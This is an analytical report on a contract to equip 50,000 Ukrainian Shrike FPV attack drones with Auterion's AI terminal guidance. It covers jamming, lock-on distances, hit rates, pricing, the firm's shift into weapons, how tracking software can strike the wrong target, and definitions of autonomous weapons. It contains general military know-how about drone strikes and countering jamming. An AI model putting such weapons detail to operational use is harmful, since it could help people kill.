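# The Auterion and SkyFall contract to put AI terminal guidance on 50,000 Shrike drones

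## The announcement and the war it belongs to

In August 2026 the American software company Auterion and the Ukrainian drone maker SkyFall announced a $100 million contract to equip 50,000 of SkyFall's Shrike attack drones with AI terminal guidance. Terminal guidance means steering a weapon during the last part of its flight. According to the two companies, a Shrike with this software can follow a target and strike it without GPS or a radio link to its pilot.

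The sum, the quantity, the date and the description of what the software does all come from the companies and remain unchecked. It is also unclear who is paying, whether the $100 million ($2,000 a drone) buys whole drones or only their guidance, when deliveries begin, and whether any of the 50,000 has flown in combat. There is better evidence about the circumstances of the deal, because Ukrainian officials, reporters and research institutes have documented the drones, the jamming and Ukraine's earlier purchases of similar guidance. Their figures describe the technology in general, though, and do not measure the Shrike itself.

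### The two companies

Lorenz Meier and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion in Zurich in 2017 to build a business on PX4, an open-source autopilot that grew out of Meier's work at ETH Zurich. The company now has its headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, and sells an operating system that runs on drones from many manufacturers, much as Android runs on phones from many manufacturers. It was already involved in Ukraine by August 2026, having won a Pentagon contract the year before to supply guidance kits for Ukrainian drones.

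SkyFall makes the Shrike, a small attack drone, and the Vampire, a much larger bomber with several rotors.

*Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), explains that developers tune AI terminal guidance to one type of drone and that soldiers cannot swap it between types in the field. That favours fitting it at the factory, which gives a software firm and a drone maker a practical reason to sign together.

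### How FPV drones came to dominate the front

The Shrike is a first-person view (FPV) drone. Its pilot steers by live video from a camera on the drone, watching through goggles or on a screen. Hobbyists raced FPV drones before armies adopted them. An armed FPV drone carries an explosive charge to the target and destroys itself there, so each strike uses up a drone even if it fails.

In the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion, small drones were used mainly for reconnaissance. From spring 2022, Ukrainian troops used commercial DJI Mavic camera drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. FPV drones, which could strike the targets that camera drones found, arrived in early 2023. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, describes them as a response to the country running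 out of artillery shells. Ukraine was also short of soldiers. *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, cites Ukrainian military sources who say that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that used to require dozens of men in trenches.

Drones make almost any movement dangerous for soldiers on the ground. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes thousands of drones, many costing only several hundred dollars, in the air each day along a 1,200 km front. Valentyn Bohdanov, who commands a Ukrainian tank platoon, told Reuters that armoured vehicles no longer enter open fields. His T-72 stays hidden under netting near the front and serves as a fixed gun. Another soldier, Andriy Meskov, ran into a building to escape an FPV drone, and it followed him in. The chief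 doctor at the Kharkiv hospital that treated him said the threat to vehicles had pushed the average evacuation time for the wounded beyond three days.

Drones account for a growing share of casualties in the war, though the exact percentages are much less certain than the trend. In an Ifri study, Kostiuk and colleagues put the share at under 10% in 2022 and at 70–80% or more by 2025, but the footnote to that passage cites an interview with a single drone-platoon commander. Reuters repeats the Ifri figures, so its report is not independent evidence. OSW gives the same 70–80% for Russian killed and wounded, citing a New York Times report. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone, but this is a warring party's claim about its own success.

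Production has grown to match, from 800,000 drones of all kinds in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), whose title gives the plan for the following year. The best figure for FPV drones alone is the 3 million supplied in 2025, which comes from Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, quoted in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025). Shmyhal called this almost two and a half times the previous year's supply, which implies a little over 1.2 million in 2024, but the Ifri study puts Ukrainian companies' FPV production that year at more than 2 million. Some of the gap may be the difference between drones built and drones delivered.

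By the minister's figure, 50,000 Shrikes are less than 2% of a year's supply, or about six days' worth. OSW reports an estimate that one brigade needs around 2,500 FPV drones a month and gets several hundred. The order would therefore meet the needs of about twenty brigades for one month.

The order is large, however, for a purchase of AI guidance. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The Auterion and SkyFall contract covers five times as many.

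### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

An ordinary FPV drone receives its pilot's commands by radio and sends back its camera's picture the same way. Jamming drowns out those signals, or the satellite signals that many drones use to navigate.

In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares jamming to drowning out a song. The signal between a drone and its operator is the song playing from a loudspeaker, and the crudest way to jam it is to set up a bigger loudspeaker. If the listener can still pick out the words, the jammer can play a second rapper at the same speed. Depending on how their makers programmed them, some jammed drones fly on, while others return to the last place where they had a stable signal.

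In the first year of the war, Russia's jammers were large systems on trucks. Kostiuk and colleagues write that during 2023 the equipment shrank to devices of 1 to 30 kg, which a vehicle or a single soldier could carry for protection. A drone attacking a protected vehicle flies towards the jammer and away from its own pilot, so interference grows as the pilot's signal fades. The drone also descends, and hills, trees or buildings come between it and the pilot. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot has to aim.

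OSW cites estimates that jamming neutralised up to 75% of all drones that both sides used in 2024. It also reports that some 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets. Jamming and armour are both among the causes, and software that completes a drone's flight does not help it penetrate armour.

Engineers found two ways around jamming. One, which Auterion sells, is software on the drone that steers the last stretch of the flight without the pilot's radio link. The other is a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries commands and video where jammers cannot reach them. The cable gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact, but it makes the drone more expensive, heavier and less agile, and the drone carries a smaller charge.

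Ukraine had early fibre-optic cable drones in 2023 but, according to OSW, set them aside in favour of AI. Russia brought cable drones to the front in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, and they helped it drive Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region. Ukraine then had to catch up, with an industry that depended on China for about 90% of the fibre on the market.

Ukraine has since caught up a good deal in cable-guided drones. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. On 19 November 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said Russian forces had also stepped up their use of cable-guided Molniya drones in several sectors, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

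Jamming is a reason to want the Shrike's software, but the software may not be the best remedy. The National Guard, at least, has mostly chosen fibre-optic cable instead. The case for onboard guidance has to rest on the drawbacks of cable, which adds weight, makes the drone less agile, reduces the explosive charge it can carry, and depends on Chinese fibre. Neither remedy is likely to work for ever. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk, because somebody always develops a countermeasure in the end.

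### Terminal guidance and lock-on in plain words

With the kind of guidance now common in Ukraine, the pilot flies the drone out by radio and finds a target through its camera, as on any other FPV flight. The pilot then selects that target for the software to follow, a step called lock-on. The software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link then fails.

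Kostiuk and colleagues compare the handover to an airliner's autopilot and place it in the final few hundred metres. CSIS gives longer distances for recognising a target and locking on to it: 300 metres in earlier systems, about 1 km on average in combat by early 2025, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Both studies found that people still decided whether to strike.

This pattern suggests that the companies' claim is narrower than it sounds. A drone that strikes "without a radio link" may well need one for most of its flight, since the pilot has to get it to the area and choose the target. The software removes the need for a link at the end of the flight. It is not established whether the Shrike's version can also search for targets and pick one by itself, and much of the legal argument about such weapons depends on whether they can.

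The label "AI" does not help to settle it, because people in Ukraine use the term for two different things, according to the Ifri study. The simpler systems follow a patch of contrast in the picture and need no training on examples. More advanced ones use machine learning to tell types of object apart, which helps the drone stay on its target when the view is cluttered or obstructed. The difference affects how the weapon can go wrong, because a simpler system cannot tell whether it is following a tank.

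### How much the guidance helps

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. For an army short of skilled pilots, the short training time may matter as much as the resistance to jamming.

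The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell. Its summary says that strikes become "three to four times more likely" to succeed, yet its own ranges imply a larger gain, since a rise from 20% to 80% is fourfold and one from 10% to 70% is sevenfold. These figures look like rough impressions from the field and should be treated as such. According to the study, precision is also not very high. Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to hit within a "reasonable radius" but do not count on it to hit a chosen point on the target.

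OSW was less optimistic seven months later, judging in October 2025 that the technology needed further development before wide use. The picture from the onboard camera was often too poor for the software to identify and track a target accurately. The software also couldn't reliably guide a drone to the weak spot on a tank, and hitting that spot often decides whether the tank survives. The two institutes may disagree less than they seem to, because a drone can reach a vehicle, and so count as a success in one tally, without destroying it.

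The order for 50,000 Shrikes came ten months after that judgement, and the software may have improved enough in that time to resolve OSW's objections. Or the buyer may know the limits and accept them, because a drone that hits somewhere on the target is worth more than one that jamming stops on the way. Trial results for the Shrike would show which explanation is right, but its hit rate under jamming and its rate of wrong or lost targets have not been established.

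## What the money buys and who is selling

In July 2025, Auterion won a $50 million Pentagon contract to supply 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, or about $1,515 a kit. The SkyFall contract's figure a year later, $2,000 a drone, is about a third higher. But the 2025 contract paid for kits without drones, so the two prices cannot be compared until it is clear what the $2,000 covers.

### Reading the price

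The guidance software in each kit runs on Skynode, Auterion's small onboard computer. According to Auterion (2025), a manually flown drone with this kit can follow and strike a moving target from up to a kilometre away. Reuters also described the kits as equipment for manually piloted drones, so the drones had to come from elsewhere. The $1,515 per kit is the Pentagon's $50 million divided by 33,000 kits, so it may also include shipping, training or support.

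The $2,000 could be the price of a complete Shrike with guidance. Many drones at the front cost several hundred dollars, and adding a $1,515 kit brings the total to roughly $2,000. If so, Auterion's guidance costs about what it did in 2025. The figures fit well, but they are round numbers, so this doesn't prove much.

The $2,000 could also cover only the computer and its software, with the drone sold separately. The buyer would then be paying a third more per kit than the Pentagon did, on a larger order, and should ask what has improved. If the $2,000 bought only a software licence, the total would be higher still, because someone would also have to pay for the computer. Auterion (2025) describes its Skynode systems as comparable in price to consumer electronics, which is too vague to rule out any of these possibilities.

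It is also unclear how the two companies divide the money. Auterion had annual revenue of around €100 million ($115 million) in late 2025, according to Reuters' *Auterion says Rheinmetall stake to boost drone software group's growth* (2025). If the whole $100 million goes to Auterion, the contract is worth almost a year of its sales at that rate. If the money buys complete drones, much of it presumably goes to SkyFall.

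The terms of Auterion's deal with another Ukrainian manufacturer, Airlogix, are clearer. The German aviation site aero.de reported in *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026) that the German government had ordered more than 5,000 long-range attack drones for Ukraine from the two companies' joint venture. Industry sources put the value at about €300 million, or up to €60,000 a drone. The Shrike is a much smaller weapon, so its price can't be estimated from that figure, but the deal shows how much the parties to such a contract can make public.

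| | Guidance kits, July 2025 | Airlogix drones, April 2026 | Shrikes, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported value | $50 million | about €300 million | $100 million |
| Quantity | 33,000 | more than 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Value per unit | about $1,515 | up to about €60,000 | $2,000 |
| What one unit is | a kit for an existing drone | a complete long-range drone | unclear |
| Who pays | the Pentagon | the German government | unclear |
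| Planned completion | end of 2025 | mid-2027 | unclear |

### What a buyer would need to know

The most important missing fact is who is paying. The contract is between a software company and a drone maker, and SkyFall may be buying guidance for drones that a government has already ordered or for drones it still hopes to sell. If the money comes from Ukraine's budget, it carries a risk that Meier has described. Resilience Media's *Auterion Raises €130M, Unveils Long-Range Strike Drone* (2025) quotes him as saying of the country's defence start-ups, "Any interruption in Ukrainian state funding would collapse most companies overnight." Money from a foreign donor would reduce that risk but would probably come with conditions.

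Delivery dates matter more for this product than for most, because guidance that works against today's jamming may not work against next year's. The 2025 kits at least had a target date. *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine’s Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems* (Khomenko) cites a Financial Times report in which Meier said deliveries would finish by the end of that year. It is unclear whether they did, although by February 2026 Auterion had supplied tens of thousands of systems for drones in Ukrainian use, according to *Auterion, the drone software startup, eyes raising $200M at a $1.2B+ valuation* (Lunden, 2026).

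The only hint about the Shrikes' timing is indirect. In late July, shortly before the announcement, Biggs (2026) interviewed Meier for *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*. Meier mentioned the 50,000 SkyFall drones and put Auterion's total for the year at more than 100,000 systems. The Shrikes could make up as much as half of that total, but the interview doesn't make clear whether it counts systems delivered or systems ordered, which could easily differ by a year's production.

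Where the drones are built may also be changing. On 20 November 2026 the two companies agreed to set up a joint venture to build Shrikes in Germany, according to hartpunkt's *Auterion und SkyFall wollen Shrike-Strike-Drohnen nun auch in Deutschland fertigen* (2026). CPM Defence Network's *Auterion und Skyfall gründen Joint Venture* (2026) adds that the plan is to make large numbers for Ukraine. It is unclear whether the German plant will build any of the 50,000 drones or is meant for later orders.

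The Airlogix venture gives a rough idea of how long such a plan takes. The partners signed a memorandum of intent in February 2026, had a production contract in April, and had built their first drones by early September. If the SkyFall venture moves at the same speed, it will build its first German Shrikes in the summer of 2027.

Exports could need permission from several governments. Auterion (2026) states that the Airlogix venture builds its drones in Germany under Ukrainian export permissions, and a German Shrike line would presumably need something similar. Auterion is an American company, so US export rules may apply to its guidance wherever the drone is built. Swiss rules may apply too, because Auterion has a research office in Zurich. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s drone dilemma*, the Swiss economics ministry confirms that Swiss export controls apply to anything a company develops in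 Switzerland, even if its headquarters are abroad. SECO's *Export Controls of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs)* (2025) makes clear that these controls also cover software. Switzerland does not allow weapons exports to countries at war, but Auterion told Swissinfo that its Zurich staff work only on civilian products. A buyer would want that assurance in the contract, since a Swiss objection could delay software updates for a weapon already in use.

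Software updates need their own contract terms. Each Shrike flies only once, so it doesn't need years of support, but an order of this size takes months to build and some of the drones will sit in storage. A buyer would want to know whether the price includes updates, for how long, and whether soldiers can install them on drones that have already left the factory.

The contract should also state exactly what the software does, because Auterion has described it inconsistently. Auterion advertised the 2025 kits as turning manually operated drones into "autonomous weapons systems". Two months later, it quoted Meier as saying that its technology keeps humans in control of targeting decisions.

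The usual protections against delivery shortfalls are payment on delivery, penalties for delay and a right to cancel, but it is unclear whether this contract has any of them. The buyer also needs to know which of the two suppliers is liable. If SkyFall's drones are ready but Auterion's computers are late, or the reverse, each company can blame the other unless one of them has taken responsibility for the finished weapon.

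Some scepticism about the headline figures is reasonable. Auterion and Airlogix called their venture one of the largest European commitments to drone production for Ukraine, but Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Ukraine war*, found it unclear what that meant. For comparison, an international coalition supplying Ukraine ordered 30,000 FPV drones in January 2025 and had delivered 85,000 drones by that October.

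### From an open-source autopilot to weapons

Auterion's technology began as a student project. In 2008 Meier, a master's student at ETH Zurich, wanted to make a drone fly itself using computer vision. The hardware and software he needed did not exist, so he recruited 14 other students to help build them, according to Auterion's own history. The project led to PX4, whose code anyone may use and change. Intel, Qualcomm and Sony had adopted it by 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lorenz Meier, 32*.

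Auterion's early plans were commercial. It raised its first $10 million in 2018 and set out to weaken the Chinese manufacturer DJI's hold on the civilian drone market (Lunden 2025, *Auterion Raises $130M on a Valuation ‘North of $600M’*). In 2020 the Pentagon made PX4 the standard software for the army's small reconnaissance drones. At that time Auterion's code of ethics expressly excluded weapons, according to Greater Zurich Area, the region's investment-promotion agency.

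The exclusion did not last. Romeo Durscher, who served on Auterion's US management team from 2021 to 2023, told Swissinfo that the company had struggled to sell to public-safety services such as firefighters, and that investors wanted a much bigger market. Ukraine became one after Russia's full-scale invasion. Meier attributes the change to a moral obligation to supply liberal democracies so that they can defend themselves. Both accounts can be true. The revised code limits sales to democratically elected governments that allow a free press, but Meier would not tell Swissinfo which countries qualify besides Ukraine and the United States. Auterion has already rewritten its code once, when its market changed, so a buyer or regulator concerned about where the technology ends up should rely on export licences and contract terms instead.

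In May 2024 Auterion moved its headquarters to Arlington, Virginia, where the Pentagon is. Auterion (2024) gave the old address as Moorpark, California, while Swissinfo describes a move from Zurich. In June the company announced Skynode S, a version of its computer for armed drones.

Investors put much more money into the weapons business than they had into the civilian one. In September 2025 Auterion raised $130 million in a round led by the American firm Bessemer Venture Partners. Of this, $25 million came from Rochefort, a lender with Pentagon backing. Orrick's *Auterion Raises $130 Million Series B Financing* (2025), written by the company's lawyers, calls that portion a credit facility, so about $105 million was investment in shares. Meier valued the company at "north of" $600 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auterion Raises $130 Million, Aims to Be Microsoft for Drones* (2025).

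By February 2026, Lunden's sources expected Auterion to raise a further $200 million at a valuation above $1.2 billion. They also said signed contracts would double its revenue to $200 million that year. A company spokesperson replied that Auterion was "not fundraising at the moment". Lunden also lists In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, among the shareholders. The US government is therefore a customer of Auterion, the backer of one of its loans and, through In-Q-Tel, an investor.

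The German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall is another shareholder. It signed a long-term cooperation agreement with Auterion in December 2024 and bought shares in November 2025. Meier told Reuters that the stake was "significant" but too small to block decisions, and that Rheinmetall was not aiming for a takeover. He did not say how large the stake was. Auterion also supplies software for Rheinmetall's loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike.

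In June 2025, Auterion signed an agreement with Taiwan's main weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, aiming to field hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones in the coming years. Auterion (2025) called this a strategic partnership. Breaking Defense reported that it was a memorandum of understanding, which normally does not oblige anyone to buy anything. Auterion's separate agreement with the Taiwanese manufacturer Thunder Tiger is a signed contract covering 25,000 drones, according to DroneLife.

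### One operating system for many drone makers

In Auterion's deals, the drone maker supplies the airframe and the factory, and Auterion supplies the software and often the computer that runs it. This is how Auterion, with 160 employees in late 2025, could talk of more than 100,000 systems a year. SkyFall gets guidance that has already been used in combat and doesn't have to hire a team to develop its own.

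A common system also helps armies manage large fleets, and an improvement made for one drone can reach others sooner. Meier told Biggs that once a force has tens of thousands of drones, the hard part is keeping them from colliding and coordinating their missions when communications are poor. The advantages of a common system are larger for reconnaissance drones and swarms than for a Shrike, which one pilot flies to one target. For the Shrike, the main benefit is probably that Auterion can spread its development costs over many customers.

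Auterion contrasts its open architecture with proprietary systems that tie a customer to one supplier. This is fair for the drones, since an army using Auterion's system can buy them from several manufacturers. It is less convincing for the software, because PX4 is free for anyone to use but Auterion sells the guidance. Developers have to tune such guidance to each type of drone, so SkyFall could not simply switch to a competitor's if Auterion raised its price or stopped supporting it. A careful buyer would ask for the right to keep using and repairing the software in that case, perhaps by having a third party hold a copy of the source code.

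If many kinds of drone use the same guidance software, one bad update or one effective Russian countermeasure could weaken all of them at once. Ukraine has so far bought guidance from many developers, which is inefficient but spreads that risk. This order concentrates the risk by putting one company's software on 50,000 drones, in addition to 33,000 kits from the same company.

Auterion's relationship with drone manufacturers is also changing. Meier told Biggs that the company always works with drone makers and is not one itself, but it co-owns the venture that builds Airlogix's drones and plans another with SkyFall. Rheinmetall, which makes its own drones, owns shares in Auterion. Other manufacturers that use the system may start to wonder whether Auterion is a neutral supplier or a competitor. Rheinmetall's stake gives SkyFall reason to wonder too, especially if Auterion has too few computers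 or engineers to serve every customer on time.

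## What the person decides and what the software does

In an FPV drone strike, somebody has to launch the drone, search for a target, recognise one, choose it and approve the attack. The drone must then follow the target and hit it, and until the last moment somebody may want to call the strike off. Terminal guidance gives some of these tasks to software, and a failed radio link changes who can still do the others.

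Military doctrine divides the choice of a target in a similar way. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) describes how NATO staffs narrow a pool of possible targets in stages. They start with political limits on what their forces may attack and end with a check, just before firing, that the object in front of the weapon is the one they approved. When a target appears suddenly and close by, the soldiers on the spot make the whole choice themselves. This is probably the usual situation for an FPV pilot.

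The table shows who makes each decision with the kind of guidance now common in Ukraine, where the pilot locks on to the target before the software takes over. It is unclear whether the Shrike divides every decision the same way.

| Decision | While the radio link holds | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Launching | the pilot or a commander | already made |
| Searching | the pilot, through the camera | ends, unless the software can search by itself |
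| Recognising | the pilot, sometimes with help from the software | ends, unless the software can recognise targets by itself |
| Choosing | the pilot, at lock-on | an earlier choice stands, and the pilot cannot make a new one |
| Approving | the pilot, sometimes a commander | an earlier approval stands, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Following | the software, after lock-on | the software |
| Striking | the software | the software |
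| Calling off | the pilot, if the design allows it | no person can; the software might break off by itself |

With this kind of guidance, lock-on usually combines choosing the target and approving the attack, because the drone needs no further permission afterwards. A manufacturer can also separate the two steps. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This approach only works if the link to the drone holds until the operator has answered. The operator's approval can also become a formality, and Sari notes the objection that a person who rubber-stamps whatever the machine proposes would still count as having made the choice.

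### When nobody can call the strike off

If the link fails before lock-on, the drone has no target and the attack normally fails. Once locked on, the drone continues to attack the target a person chose even if the link fails, but nobody can then stop it.

When the link to an FPV drone fails, the pilot can no longer call off the strike, whether or not the drone has guidance. Without guidance the drone will probably miss, so being unable to call off the strike matters less. The buyer is paying for guidance because it makes a hit much more likely.

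The time from lock-on to impact is short, though it depends on the distance. CSIS gave lock-on distances of 300 metres, 1 km and 2 km, which a drone at an assumed speed of 100 km/h covers in about 11, 36 and 72 seconds. A longer lock-on distance helps against jamming, because the pilot needs the link for less of the flight, but it also lengthens the period in which the pilot may be unable to intervene.

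The link can also fail in only one direction. If the pilot's commands stop getting through but the video continues, the pilot may see the drone approaching something it should not hit and be unable to stop it. If the video fails first, a command to stop might still reach the drone, but the pilot could no longer see whether one was needed.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that weapons nobody can recall are not new. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomy in weapons, thinks the phrase human "in the loop" wrongly implies constant supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack. His example is a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to look for its target after launch, in a place where radio does not work. Nobody can overrule the missile, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has decided to fire.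 Horowitz thinks human judgment belongs in those two decisions. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) likewise reports growing agreement that people can exercise judgment before they deploy a weapon.

By that standard, a Shrike that loses its link after lock-on is an easy case. Its pilot chose a particular object, probably within a minute or so of impact, whereas Horowitz's missile has to find its own target. A stricter standard is "meaningful human control", which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines as direct oversight of a system's actions and the ability to intervene in them. The Shrike would not meet that standard in its last seconds, and neither would an artillery shell.

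Horowitz is right that armies have long used weapons they cannot recall. But the missile in his example flies where there are usually few civilians, and he accepts that autonomy is easier to justify in such "cleaner" surroundings than for a tank fighting on the ground. FPV drones attack vehicles and people on the ground. A drone on a fibre-optic cable is a more useful comparison for a buyer. Where either drone could do the job, the cable gives the pilot a chance to call off the attack, which the laws of war sometimes require.

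Once the link has failed, only the software can break off the attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its operator intended to end the attack or ask the operator for further input. A drone without a link cannot ask, so it would have to end the attack. Some weapons already do this in a limited way. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, breaks off if the radar stops transmitting, according to the sources Sari cites. It does so because it has lost the signal it was following, without judging whether the attack is still right.

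### How a strike can go wrong

Some mistakes come from the FPV pilot, who picks a target from a small and often poor picture and may take a civilian van for a military one. The view improves as the drone approaches, so the pilot has a chance to correct the mistake while the link holds. If the pilot locks on early and the link then drops, the pilot can't correct a choice made from further away.

A pilot can also choose correctly but misunderstand what the software is following, for example when two vehicles stand close together. The Pentagon's 2012 policy, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed human error and failures of human-machine interaction as separate causes of unintended attacks. The Pentagon now requires controls that clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's and give feedback on the system's status. For a Shrike pilot, this would mean being able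 to see, before the link fails, which object the software has locked on to.

The software may also switch to the wrong object after the pilot has chosen correctly. For example, if the target passes behind trees and another vehicle crosses in front of it, the drone may follow the second vehicle instead. Sari points out that tracking keeps the drone on the target the pilot chose. If tracking fails, the drone may hit something the pilot did not decide to attack.

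More advanced software does not remove this risk. A system trained on examples relies on features that usually go with a type of target, so it can misidentify something else that shares them. The enemy also has good reason to cause such errors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in its *Frequently asked questions* that AI systems are particularly prone to failure where opponents try to deceive them.

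A target's legal status can change after the pilot chooses it, even if neither the pilot nor the software makes a mistake. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds, for example by surrendering or falling wounded. A civilian vehicle that an army uses to move troops is a military target only during that use. These examples concern weapons that select their own targets, and the ICRC's analysis does not extend to weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen. A lock-on weapon leaves much less time for such changes, but they can still happen.

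The target may also move. In the 36 seconds a drone takes to fly 1 km at 100 km/h, a lorry travelling at 50 km/h covers 500 metres, which could take it from an empty road into a village. More accurate tracking does not help, because the software would follow the lorry into the village as designed. Only a person who can see the change and stop the drone, or a software rule that happens to cover the situation, would prevent the strike.

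Many of these errors would not show up in a simple hit rate, because a strike on the wrong lorry would still count as a hit. If the video failed with the link, the pilot may never find out what the drone struck.

### Two meanings of "autonomous targeting"

People use "autonomous targeting" both for software that follows an object a person has chosen and for software that finds and chooses objects itself. A drone with either kind of software can strike without a radio link, so a report of such a strike does not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

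AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is an example of the first kind. Just Security reports that earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, but that operators flew them until the final dive. The Harpy is an example of the second. Its operators authorize it to attack hostile radars and send it to an area, where it circles, compares the signals it detects with a stored library, and selects an individual radar to attack. The operators don't need to know where any of the radars are.

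Other weapons fall between the two. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security, operators selected groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could identify and prioritise targets with computer vision and continue after losing the radio signal. It is unclear from that account whether the operators or the software picked each aircraft.

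"Identify" is just as slippery. Sari finds at least five meanings of the word in UN talks on autonomous weapons:

- noticing that an object is there at all
- confirming that it is the particular target somebody has already chosen
- matching it to a stored description of a type of target
- deciding, before launch, what belongs in that type
- judging that the object is a lawful target.

A manufacturer could truthfully say that its drone "identifies" tanks if the software did only the third of these tasks, but a reader might easily think the claim includes the last, which is much harder.

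The difference between following a target and finding one becomes less clear when the software loses its target. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is doubtful that anybody chose the tanks they hit. The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons has similarly distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have selected and a category of targets from which the weapon selects.

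The same problem can arise with one drone and one vehicle. Suppose the vehicle disappears behind a building and a similar one comes out the other side. If the drone locks on to the second vehicle by itself, the software has chosen a target, even though a person chose the first one. The Department of Defense policy that the 2023 directive replaced addressed this directly for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. If communications failed, the weapon was not to select and attack anything an operator had not already selected.

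A weapon's settings can determine whether it may attack a second target. Sari reports that the manufacturer of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets, has said users should set their own policy on whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target. A demonstration therefore proves only what a weapon did with the settings used that day. A later software update could in principle let a drone that follows chosen targets look for new ones.

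Commercial pressure adds to the confusion. Just Security observes that defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Sometimes a manufacturer prefers the more modest description. A UN panel reported in 2021 that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, used in Libya, could "fire, forget and find", and some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that conclusion and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

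### What the companies have claimed

Of the decisions in the table above, following and striking the target are the only ones that Auterion and SkyFall have said the Shrike's software handles. Their claim is consistent with a drone whose pilot locks on to the target first. They have not said that the drone can find a target by itself.

Auterion's statements about its 2025 kits are inconsistent and don't establish whether a person chooses each target. The advertising used the word "autonomous" but described only following and striking a target. Meier's assurance that humans stay in control of targeting decisions could mean that a pilot chooses each vehicle, or that a person chooses a type of vehicle and the software finds and strikes one, as with the Harpy.

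It therefore remains unclear whether the software searches for, recognises or chooses targets, and whether the pilot can cancel after lock-on while the link still holds. A buyer should especially ask what the drone does if it loses its target after the link has failed. If it breaks off the attack, the pilot's choice still limits what it will attack, but if it looks for another target, the software is choosing targets too.

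## Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon

If the Shrike can look for its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon under US defence policy, the Red Cross's definition and the text that government experts agreed at the UN in September 2026. If it only follows a vehicle that its pilot has chosen, it is not one under the first two, and most probably not under the third. The definitions can differ on cases in between, such as a drone that loses its target and picks up another, or one with a search function that nobody has switched on.

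None of these definitions legally binds a Ukrainian drone unit. The US policy governs only the Defense Department, and a 2026 order calls for its revision. The Red Cross proposed its definition for a treaty that does not yet exist, and the UN text is a set of agreed points that states may turn into rules. The label still matters because many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before the Pentagon can field them, and a treaty based on the UN text would cover only weapons that fit its description. The laws of war apply to a drone whether or not it fits that description.

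### The Pentagon's definition

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that a human supervises and can stop.

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department gives terminal guidance towards a selected target as an example, provided the operator keeps control over target selection. Under the same condition, the software may also track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot.

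The person may pick a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group. The department's examples are a flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets or a specific model of tank does not qualify, so a weapon sent against any T-72 is autonomous, while one sent against five particular tanks is semi-autonomous.

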